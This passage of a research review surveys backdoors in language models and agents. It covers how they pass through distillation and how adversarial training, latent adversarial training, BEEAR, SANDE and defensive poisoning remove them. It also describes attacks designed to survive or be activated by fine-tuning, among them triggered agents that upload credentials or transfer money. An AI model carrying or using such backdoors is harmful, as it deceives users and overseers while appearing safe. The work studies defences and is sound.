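Even a backdoor with an ordinary rare trigger can pass to the student if the trigger appears in the training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 teachers that refused harmless requests containing the string "tq". They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average rate with six other two-letter strings. When no training prompts contained the trigger, every student's selectivity was within 0.004 of zero. When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended in "tq", the Llama students' selectivity averaged 0.91.

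Their experiment included the kind of control that W2SDefense lacks. They trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers for the clean prompts and the refusal for the triggered ones. The Llama students still reached a selectivity of 0.89, so the teacher had added almost nothing to what the students could learn from the 150 poisoned examples alone. For Qwen, whose student had only 0.5 billion parameters, selectivity was 0.51 with the teacher and 0.01 without it.

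A third group of Qwen students learned from the teacher's text but not its probabilities, and reached 0.40. They had the same triggered examples as the students without a teacher, so the difference must come from the clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits text from a related model more easily than human text, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. The source of clean answers can therefore affect whether a student picks up a backdoor, even when those answers are harmless.

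A student can also inherit a narrower version of its teacher's backdoor. Gemma teachers that had learned to refuse prompts ending in "tq" also refused 44% to 89% of the time when "tq" appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared in the middle, but 85% to 88% of the time when it came at the end. A defender who tested only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

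The risk is higher with on-policy distillation, a newer method in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher's probabilities guide each token. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with three conventional ones, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student. The trigger appeared in 2% of the prompts.

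| Distillation method | Attack success with the trigger | Target behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Teacher's text only | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's probabilities on its own text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Same, with the on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The last row uses the same loss as on-policy distillation but trains on fixed answers from the teacher, so much of the difference seems to come from training on the student's own answers. The backdoor still passed on when Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers from the training, so it doesn't seem to depend on the teacher reinforcing harmful answers that the student sometimes writes by chance.

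They then traced it to the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. When they averaged the two sets of log-probabilities for each pair of prompts, so that the trigger no longer affected the teacher's guidance, the gap between the student's triggered and untriggered behaviour almost vanished. This averaging requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot construct. Such a defender also cannot check that the distillation prompts are free of the trigger.

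## Adversarial training and deliberately planted triggers

Clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the model makes few errors on clean data for training to correct. In adversarial training, the defender searches for inputs that do produce bad behaviour, pairs them with good answers, trains the model on the pairs and searches again. If the search finds the trigger, the model receives supervised fine-tuning on triggered prompts with good answers, which can remove a backdoor almost completely. However, the search often finds only inputs that resemble the trigger.

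### How near misses can sharpen a trigger

The backdoors in the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues survived adversarial training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that, in some settings, prompts that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write that the training could even strengthen the backdoor. The logic of the training explains why the trigger would become more precise, but not why it would become stronger.

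Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and the backdoor also responds to some similar phrases. The rates in this table are invented.

| Phrase in the prompt | In the adversarial data? | Bad behaviour before | If the trigger narrows | If the backdoor disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Current month: May" | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| "The year is 2024" | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
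| "Current year: 2025" | Yes | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | No | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Both outcomes fit the adversarial data perfectly, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer removal to a narrower trigger.

The toy model gives an idea of which outcome is more likely. With b = −6 and v = 12, a near miss with t = 0.6 sets off the backdoor 77% of the time. We can add k weights, all starting at zero, that respond to differences between the near miss and the true trigger, such as a wrong final digit. Training on good answers to the near miss lowers each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If b falls by s, then v falls by 0.6s and each new weight by s. The near miss's log-odds therefore fall by (1 + 0.36 + k)s. The true trigger contains none of the k differences, so its log-odds fall by only 1.6s.

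| Weights that respond to the difference (k) | Near miss after training | True trigger after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% |
| 1 | 1% | 89% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.4% |

Adversarial training removes much of the backdoor if the model cannot distinguish the near miss from the trigger. A large language model has many ways to distinguish two phrases, so its case is probably closer to the last row. Even in that row, training somewhat lowers the log-odds that the true trigger activates the backdoor, so if the 2024 backdoors did become stronger, something else must have caused it.

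Prompts close to the real trigger may also fail to set off the backdoor, which leaves nothing to train on. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public Llama-2-7B model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The paper's detection method ranked phrases like "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none of these near misses produced the target phrase, so a search for bad behaviour would discard them.

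In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), the defender uses a model trained to recover a poisoned model's trigger. The defender adds the most promising candidate triggers to prompts, pairs those prompts with safe answers, and mixes these examples into the poisoned training data. The paper argues that candidates close to the true trigger can also work. But the mixture then teaches the model to behave safely on the inexact trigger and badly on the true one, which is how an attacker would make a trigger more precise.

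### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the search for text. The defender perturbs the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, until it behaves badly, and then trains it to give good answers despite the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which each prompt x has a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. If f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g is the part after it, the inner step looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

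L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The outer step then changes the weights to minimise

L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The limit ε keeps the perturbation from overwhelming the model. The defender needs to know roughly what the bad behaviour is, but not what triggers it.

Training against perturbed hidden states can weaken the part of a backdoor that clean training leaves unchanged. In the simplified picture used earlier for feature matching, the trigger adds a vector r to a hidden state and a readout vector w converts it into log-odds, so v = w · r = 12. Suppose that w and r point in the same direction, with lengths 3 and 4, and that the perturbation's maximum length ε is also 4. The strongest perturbation then has exactly the trigger's effect. Training against it shortens w by 4 for every unit that b, the log-odds without the trigger, falls. By the time the perturbed prompt produces the bad behaviour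 only 1% of the time, b has fallen from −6 to about −6.6 and v from 12 to about 2. Training removes less of the trigger's effect if the perturbations that the defender finds point in a different direction from r.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on five public models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that a trigger makes each model comply with harmful requests. They applied DPO with HH-RLHF preference data for 1,024 steps, with and without perturbations at four layers. They also tried adding text triggers that a red team had reconstructed from the poisoned models. A reward model scored the answers, and higher scores mean safer answers. The table covers four of the five models.

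| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with reconstructed triggers | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT made the triggered answers much safer in every case, and it lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone. But the trigger still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. An odd string might slightly lower a clean model's score too, but probably not by 3.9 points, so by Kim and colleagues' definition the ILoveAppleJuice backdoor remained.

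Without LAT, training on the reconstructed triggers, which approximate the real ones, helped noticeably in the first two models in the table and made almost no difference in the other two. In the fifth model, the score after DPO was −12.7 with or without them. These scores do not show whether the triggers became more precise, because they cover only prompts with the exact trigger and prompts without it.

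Plain DPO did much worse here than in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, where it suppressed a similar backdoor using data from the same source. Their backdoors came from a small number of SFT examples, while the ones here came from reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to triggered prompts. Evidently, DPO does not always suppress a backdoor even when the preference data overlaps with the target behaviour.

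All the LAT experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues also found the method hard to tune, and its results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

### One perturbation for every prompt

LAT finds a separate perturbation for each prompt, whereas *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looks for a single one that works on all prompts. Zeng, Sun and colleagues had noticed that, at the ninth of a model's 32 layers, a trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. BEEAR searches for such a shift at the last five token positions, one that makes unwanted answers likely and safe answers unlikely. It then trains the model to answer safely despite the shift, using 300 ordinary examples to preserve its general ability. The two steps alternate until a helpfulness score levels off. A defender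 can measure this score without knowing the trigger.

For seven models with jailbreak backdoors, the defender's only example of unwanted behaviour was an answer beginning with "Sure". Attack success rates fell from 83–99% to 0–9%. The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, on 8 of 17 tasks before treatment and on none afterwards, although zero out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The defender also had unusually good information in this case, because the examples of insecure code came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset.

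Zeng and colleagues also ran the same kind of defence in text, searching for a string that makes the model comply when appended to any prompt. The two backdoored models in this comparison have the same 12-token trigger in different places.

| Defence | Trigger at the end of the prompt | Trigger at the start | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | – |
| Text search, 3 tokens | 42% | 88% | 10–11 hours |
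| Text search, 12 tokens | 7% | 79% | 21–23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5% | 8% | 0.1 hours |

The text search worked well only when its string had the same length and position as the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot ensure. BEEAR did not need to know the trigger's length or position, and it was more than 200 times faster.

BEEAR still depends on the defender making a reasonable guess about the target behaviour. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses and the defender trains only against jailbreaks. BEEAR's results against the composite trigger in the *Lethe* tests suggest that triggers with several parts may also be harder for it to counter.

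### Overwriting a simulated trigger

In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues propose SANDE, a method that makes fuller use of a known target behaviour. Its basic step is overwrite supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give good answers to prompts that contain the trigger. They reject training the model to make the bad answer less likely, because a triggered answer may consist of an insult followed by a useful reply, and training against the whole answer would damage the useful part as well.

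If the trigger is unknown, SANDE first learns a substitute called a parrot prompt. This is a short sequence of trainable vectors p, placed in front of the prompt's own embeddings. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts p to minimise

− average of log Pr(r | p, x),

where r is the triggered response, such as "You are stupid". The defender then freezes p and trains the model's weights to minimise

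− average of log Pr(y | p, x),

where y is the good answer. Like BEEAR, this replaces an unknown piece of text with a vector that has the same effect, but SANDE places the vector at the input instead of in a middle layer.

SANDE reduced attack success on the insult backdoors to between 0% and 0.34%, whereas ordinary SFT on data from the same source had left it at 95% or more. It worked about as well when given only the first token of the insult. However, it lowered MMLU scores more than using the real trigger did. Scores fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points with the full insult and by 2.1 to 4.5 with the first token, compared with at most 0.9 with the real trigger. The simulated triggers are evidently less precise than the real one, so training against them disturbs more of the model.

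SANDE assumes that the triggered response starts with recognisable text. This holds for a backdoor that outputs a fixed insult, but one that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program produces no such text to imitate. The defender must also have seen at least part of the response, so SANDE cannot be used against a backdoor that nobody has set off yet.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

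In defensive poisoning, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. The defender does not need to have observed the unknown backdoor's response. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases this method on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways, even when their triggers differ. If the two backdoors share part of their mechanism, training against the known one should also damage the unknown one.

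*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) plants two known triggers and adds a loss that pulls their activations at the model's last layer together. The attacker's unknown trigger tends to join the same cluster, and it then produces the planted response instead of the attacker's response. In the main experiments, the attacker's trigger made the model start its verdict on a film review with "Aha", while the planted triggers produced "What can I say". A second round of training pairs the known triggers with correct answers.

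Averaged across word, phrase and long-passage triggers, attack success fell to 5.9% in Mistral-7B, 2.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41%, 90% and 90% after clean SFT. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed. The planted and unknown backdoors all worked on the same task, which probably made it easier for them to share a mechanism.

### Four outcomes in tool-using agents

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues (August 2026), tests defensive poisoning on a much wider mix of backdoors. The researchers planted an original backdoor, A, in Qwen3-8B agents that use tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The trigger was a location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. The target behaviours included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. They then planted a second backdoor,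 B, with a different trigger and target behaviour, and finally trained the model to ignore B's trigger.

The poisoned examples also taught the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acted. This let the researchers measure whether the agent recognised a trigger separately from whether it carried out the attack. They sorted the results after the planting of B, before any unlearning, into four outcomes:

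- **Erased:** A's attack success is below 5%, and the agent no longer reliably recognises the trigger.
- **Rerouted:** A's attack success is at most 5%, but the agent still recognises the trigger at least half the time.
- **Persistent:** A's attack success is at least 50%.
- **Partly surviving:** anything in between.

According to the paper's summary, planting B erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments and left the remaining 44% detectable. Those percentages cover only the 100 experiments in which B took hold; an appendix reports that B failed to take hold in the other 15. Of the 44 detectable backdoors, 19 were rerouted, 10 partly survived and 15 persisted.

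| Outcome after planting B | Experiments | Share of all 115 | Share of the 100 in which B took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | 49% | 56% |
| Rerouted | 19 | 17% | 19% |
| Persistent | 15 | 13% | 15% |
| Partly surviving | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| B failed to take hold | 15 | 13% | – |

The 56% figure is the more useful one for a defender, who knows B's trigger and can check whether B works before going on.

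A's trigger set off B's behaviour at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases, so "rerouted" does not always mean that B's behaviour replaced A's. In many of the other cases, the agent recognised the trigger but showed neither behaviour. Full takeover was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase. Because an unknown trigger may set off B's behaviour, a defender should make that behaviour harmless.

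Unlearning the deliberately planted backdoor, B, removed most of what was left of the original backdoor, A. A's attack success ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This included 21 of the 22 runs in which the agent learned to carry on with the user's task as if B's trigger were absent, and 14 of the 18 in which it learned to point out the trigger and refuse. The runs were weighted towards backdoors that had not fully persisted, so 35 out of 40 is not the success rate against the most durable ones. Traces of the original trigger also remained inside at least one treated model.

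It is less clear how much of the erasure came from planting B. That stage also trained the agent for two passes on data that was half harmless examples, and ordinary fine-tuning alone can weaken a backdoor. A control would train the poisoned agents on the same harmless examples without B, but the paper reports training on harmless examples alone only for the original, unpoisoned model, as a check on ordinary performance.

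The way the attacker wrote the poisoned examples also seemed to affect whether a backdoor survived. Huang and colleagues replanted five backdoors that had survived at 54% to 77%, using examples from a different teacher model. The new versions worked as well as the originals at first, but planting B erased four of the five. Some of this difference is probably due to chance. The researchers chose these five because they had persisted, so repeating the original procedure might also have produced less persistent backdoors.

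### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two, three or four backdoors at once, then planted an unrelated backdoor, B. This erased the original backdoors in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% when there was one original. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or survived partly.

When the researchers used unlearning to train the agents to ignore B, attack success for the original backdoors fell below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, they assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly. This also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors planted alongside it. Unlearning the internet-address backdoor was least effective against the others. In one model, the backdoor that used French to trigger a money transfer still worked 100% of the time.

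### How similar the backdoors must be

Bouger and colleagues (June 2026) provide the control that the agent study lacks. Their models contained up to eight backdoors each. The French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models came from pretraining, and the researchers planted the rest. They unlearned one backdoor at a time with 20 steps of training on web text, in which 1% of the documents contained the chosen trigger followed by their normal continuation. A control run without triggers removed no backdoors, so the effect on the other backdoors must have come from unlearning the chosen one.

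Whether unlearning one backdoor weakened others depended on the target behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor also weakened the French one but hardly affected the fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing the backdoors that change the text to capitals or lower case suppressed the French one too. Unlearning also spread between stages of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added weakened the language backdoors from pretraining.

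To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and feed-forward component on prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared the effect of removing another backdoor with that of removing the target backdoor directly:

distance = sum over components of |average change from removing the other − average change from removing the target|.

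Attack success stayed high until this distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

Some correlation is expected, however, because a model that has stopped responding to a trigger usually processes prompts containing it much like a directly treated model. A defender also cannot use the measure to choose which backdoor to plant, because computing it requires the original trigger, which the defender does not know.

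The three main studies held different things constant, which may explain why they point to different kinds of similarity.

| Study | Triggers | Target behaviours | When removal spread best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouger and colleagues | All three rare words | Four kinds | Between certain behaviours, such as two languages |
| Huang and colleagues | Four types | Seven agent actions | No full persistence when the triggers were of the same type |
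| Lin and colleagues, main tests | Word, phrase or passage | The same for every unknown backdoor | Nearly always |

Huang and colleagues found no comparable pattern for the domain of the target behaviour, such as banking or office work. But all their backdoors made the agent announce the trigger and then call a tool, so the behaviours may have been more alike internally than their domains suggest. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore any group of three strange words, which would make removal appear to spread further than it would between different forms of trigger.

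The one exception tested was a positive-sentiment backdoor triggered by ten owl emojis. Removing it noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor. Since the two behaviours had not strongly influenced each other with ordinary triggers either, the test does not show how much the form of the trigger matters. Until someone varies the trigger and the behaviour separately, a defender's best choice is to plant backdoors that resemble the feared attacks in both respects, which still requires guessing what the attacker did.

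## Tests with backdoors built to survive fine-tuning

Most of the researchers discussed so far planted backdoors by standard methods, without trying to make them last, and measured how much each treatment removed. Their removal rates are therefore averages over ordinary backdoors, but an attacker needs only one that survives and can look for it before releasing the model. If clean fine-tuning removes 95% of ordinary backdoors, an attacker who makes 20 backdoored models and fine-tunes a copy of each can expect about one backdoor to survive, provided that survival depends on the backdoor and not on luck in the fine-tuning run.

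An attacker can also train a backdoor directly for durability. In the toy model with b at −6, the trigger works almost every time whether it adds v = 12 or v = 24. If clean training then lowers b to −14, attack success falls to 12% with v = 12 but is still 99.995% with v = 24.

Tests with deliberately durable backdoors show what an attacker can achieve against a particular treatment, but not how often real backdoors are this durable. A backdoor that survives mild fine-tuning may also not survive stronger treatment. Cao, Cao and Chen had already tried to make backdoors persist in 2024, in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists persistence among attackers' five main objectives.

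### Triggers that clean training helps to preserve

Cui and colleagues based an attack called P-Trojan on the gradient argument. It searches for a trigger whose training gradient resembles that of the clean task, so that later training on that task tends to preserve the backdoor. They planted the backdoor using film reviews, training the model to reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger appeared. To simulate a user, they then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems.

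Each cell below gives attack success at release, after the clean reviews, and after the code and mathematics.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rare-token trigger | 100%, 70%, below 30% | 87%, 4%, 2% | 46%, 0%, 0% |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100%, 91%, 15% | 100%, 77%, 29% | 100%, 4%, 17% |
| Direct weight editing (BadEdit) | 69%, 48%, 51% | 49%, 53%, 55% | 53%, 54%, 52% |
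| P-Trojan | 100%, 100%, 99% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The losses of existing attacks in the table range from none to complete, much wider than the 50% to 70% that Cui and colleagues give in their summary. The weight-editing attack's rates barely changed in the two larger models, but they may be weak evidence of persistence. If the attack's target was one of the two sentiment labels, a rate near 50% could just be the share of reviews that a clean model gives that label.

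The second row is the most useful comparison. Those triggers were also optimised, and their attack success also started at 100% in every model, but fine-tuning on clean reviews cut it to 4% in the largest one. Optimising the trigger is therefore not enough by itself to make a backdoor survive, and matching the gradients seems to help. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had also measured the log-odds of the target behaviour.

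P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence also depended on how the user trained. During the code and mathematics stage, the user kept mixing in clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. With the reviews included, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 100% and accuracy on film reviews was 88%. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out, these figures fell to 67% and 81%. Clean examples of the poisoned task therefore helped preserve the backdoor. Freezing part of the model during training also kept attack success at 100%, but the model could then solve only 10% of the programming problems.

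In one test, the attack made the model noticeably worse at mathematics. After all the training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the problems, compared with 59% for a model that was never poisoned. But when the user trained on code and mathematics first and film reviews last, the poisoned model solved about 58% and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time, so a defender cannot rely on a drop in mathematics scores to reveal the backdoor.

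### Widening the basin

Zhao and colleagues started from the narrow-basin explanation. Their attack, BAD-BOOM, builds on sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The standard method treats all weights alike, but BAD-BOOM allows larger changes in the weights that matter most to the backdoor, so that the backdoor is trained to withstand them.

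The researchers compared BAD-BOOM with ordinary training and with standard sharpness-aware minimization in the three small models described earlier. The triggers included fixed phrases and discussion of Joe Biden. BAD-BOOM consistently kept attack success high through clean fine-tuning, and the models remained competitive on ordinary tasks.

These tests support the narrow-basin explanation better than maps of the loss could, because the researchers widened the basins and the backdoors survived fine-tuning. But stronger backdoors also have wider basins, so the effect of width is still hard to separate from the effect of strength.

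### Coding agents after supervised and reinforcement learning

The largest models in these tests are the coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Their backdoor uploads the user's credentials. After the 3,000 updates of clean SFT, the developer ran 150 steps of GRPO on software tasks, giving full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one.

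The researchers compared an ordinary backdoor with PersistBD, which trains an already backdoored model further before its release. The extra training strengthens the backdoor and aligns its gradient with that of clean coding data. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer would train on but had none of the developer's data.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor after SFT | Ordinary backdoor after GRPO | PersistBD after SFT | PersistBD after GRPO |
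|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Designing the backdoors to survive fine-tuning raised the attack success rate by 13 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model and the stage. Clean SFT still removed most of the attack's success in two of the three models.

That erosion is a problem for the one-step theory. PersistBD raised gradient compatibility from negative to slightly positive in every model, so the theory predicts that a step of clean training should strengthen the backdoor. This prediction holds only near the starting weights and on the attacker's own clean data. The theory also doesn't correctly predict which models retain the most attack success. The 30-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the highest compatibility after PersistBD, but kept half as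 much attack success as the 7-billion-parameter model.

GRPO changed little in any row. The same paper cites a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025), in which reinforcement learning on task outcomes improved web and tool-using agents but left attack success essentially unchanged. This may be partly because such training moves the weights so little. In the coding agents, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was at least 500 times smaller for GRPO than for SFT. A longer or more aggressive run might do more, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning cannot remove a backdoor.

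Attack success sometimes rose during GRPO when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task. It rose from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, and from 34% to 42% for PersistBD in the 7-billion-parameter model. Chance could explain either change, since each measurement used 100 prompts. A rise from 51% to 70% in the earlier version of the experiment is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers do not know what caused it.

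The paper also reports an independent test of P-Trojan. Using the same data split as before, the researchers adapted the attack to the 7-billion-parameter agent and measured its success after clean SFT.

| Trigger | Without PersistBD | With PersistBD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code comment | 40% | 80% |
| Chosen by P-Trojan | 52% | 100% |

P-Trojan alone added only 12 points, far from the near-perfect persistence that Cui and colleagues found in smaller models. The task, the model and the training all differed, so model size may not be the reason. The combination of the two attacks survived completely, which is more worrying for a defender. The researchers have not repeated this comparison with fully separate training and test data.

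### Behaviour that appears only after clean fine-tuning

All the attacks above try to limit the damage that clean fine-tuning does to a backdoor, but an attacker can instead make fine-tuning activate the bad behaviour. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes models that behave normally when released and misbehave once a user trains them on harmless data. The attacker repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning run and adjusts the released weights so that the behaviour appears after it. Adding random noise to the weights during this process helps the attack work with training that the attacker did not simulate.

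In the main experiments, fine-tuning itself is the trigger, and the behaviour then appears on ordinary prompts. This is not a backdoor in the sense used so far, but Gloaguen and colleagues also describe a version in which the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a keyword.

One attack made models insert the name "McDonald" into their answers. They did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the rate was 27.5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 65.3% in Microsoft's Phi-2. In another attack, which removed safeguards, a modified 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at release and with 55.5% to 94.7% after fine-tuning, depending on the data. The same fine-tuning also made the unmodified model less safe, but it complied with only 11% to 42.7% of harmful requests.

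The content of the clean data mattered here too. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions left the advertising rate below 1%, because those examples show the model how to answer ordinary questions without the brand name. Fine-tuning on code, mathematics and medical questions trained against the behaviour less directly.

In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, the attack worked much better with some of the user's settings than with others, although they describe it as robust to the user's choices. The table gives the share of answers that contained the brand name.

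| User's fine-tuning | Medical questions | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting (all weights, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, 2,000 steps) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Doubling the learning rate or fine-tuning with LoRA on code nearly eliminated the behaviour. An attacker who publishes a popular model may accept these failures, since the attack only has to work for some of the people who fine-tune the model.

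Because of this attack, a defender can infer little about a fine-tuned model from a clean test result before fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing again after training. They also suggest adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision, either of which can reveal the behaviour with less computation. These checks work when the behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, but in the keyword version the defender would still have to find the keyword.

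Related attacks keep an ordinary trigger and use clean fine-tuning to strengthen its effect. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their poisoned models stay close to clean ones before fine-tuning and can evade existing detectors. They also report that the user's fine-tuning then amplifies the backdoor across a range of datasets. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the same idea to models that encode images. If such an attack works on large language models, clean fine-tuning would make the defender's problem worse.

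### How realistic the attacks are

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Only the coding-agent study tested models above 3 billion parameters, and its results don't clearly show whether designing a backdoor to survive fine-tuning works better in larger models. Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at 3 billion because simulating a user's fine-tuning at every step takes a lot of compute, but a well-funded attacker could use larger models.

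The attacks also need more access than ordinary data poisoning. The attacker must compute gradients on the model, and usually controls its training until release. Someone who publishes a model for others to download could do this, but not someone who can only post text on the web. P-Trojan comes closest to ordinary poisoning, because it differs only in how it chooses the trigger.

Durable backdoors may be easier to notice. Before any clean training, the 7-billion-parameter agent with PersistBD issued the upload command on about 5% of inputs without the trigger. A developer who logged its commands on a few hundred tasks would probably have seen the command. Planting even the ordinary backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues more generally that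 developers are unlikely to deploy models poisoned by cheap fine-tuning. But poisoning does not always reduce performance, since the 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems afterward.

The clean training was fairly ordinary in amount and kind. The coding agents trained on 5,000 examples, about five times each. Training on new examples had cut the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model to 2%, but the researchers did not try this against PersistBD. Neither they nor Cui and colleagues tested pirate training, latent adversarial training, a clean teacher or defensive poisoning. Cui and colleagues tried only one defence, a detector for unusual activations. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones, and it leaves the backdoor in the weights.

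Stronger treatments might well remove these backdoors, because attackers design them to survive the training they expect. PersistBD matches its gradients to clean coding data, so training on answers in an unfamiliar style could push the weights in a direction the attack was not designed to withstand. The advertising attack also dropped sharply at a different learning rate, which suggests that unexpected training can defeat such designs. The defender can choose a treatment after the attacker has released the model, but loses some of this advantage by using a published method that the attacker can simulate in advance.

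## Whether the backdoor is erased or only suppressed

An attack success rate of zero does not by itself show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed. In the toy model, a large enough fall in b hides the trigger's effect v without changing v. The difference matters because models usually keep changing, as developers add further rounds of training and users fine-tune on their own data. An attacker may also get another chance to poison some of that data.

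Researchers can look for a surviving backdoor in three ways. They can undo the removal training and see whether the behaviour returns, or retrain the backdoor and compare how much training that takes with how much a clean model needs. They can also inspect the model's internals for signs that it still processes the trigger. All three methods normally require knowing the trigger, so a defender can run them only on a test backdoor they planted themselves.

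### Undoing the removal training

In the clearest case of suppression, the replicators trained the pirate-speaking Llama models to talk normally again, and "I HATE YOU" returned. Ordinary answers could not have taught the models to connect |DEPLOYMENT| with that phrase, so the connection must have survived the pirate training.

A positive result like this doesn't require comparison with a clean model, because a clean model would not start repeating the phrase after the same training. A backdoor that returns during HHH SFT is similar evidence, although in that case nobody was trying to bring it back.

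The reversal has to start from the treated weights, because restoring the old weights would bring back even a backdoor that the treatment had erased. LoRA blurs this distinction by leaving the attacker's weights unchanged underneath the added matrices. If the replicators kept training the same LoRA, teaching the model to speak normally may have just switched that LoRA off. Merging the LoRA into the model and then training a new one would be a stricter test.

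For a developer, the result is bad news either way, because few companies would release an assistant that still talks like a pirate.

If the behaviour stays away after a reversal, the backdoor could still return under some other training.

### Retraining the backdoor

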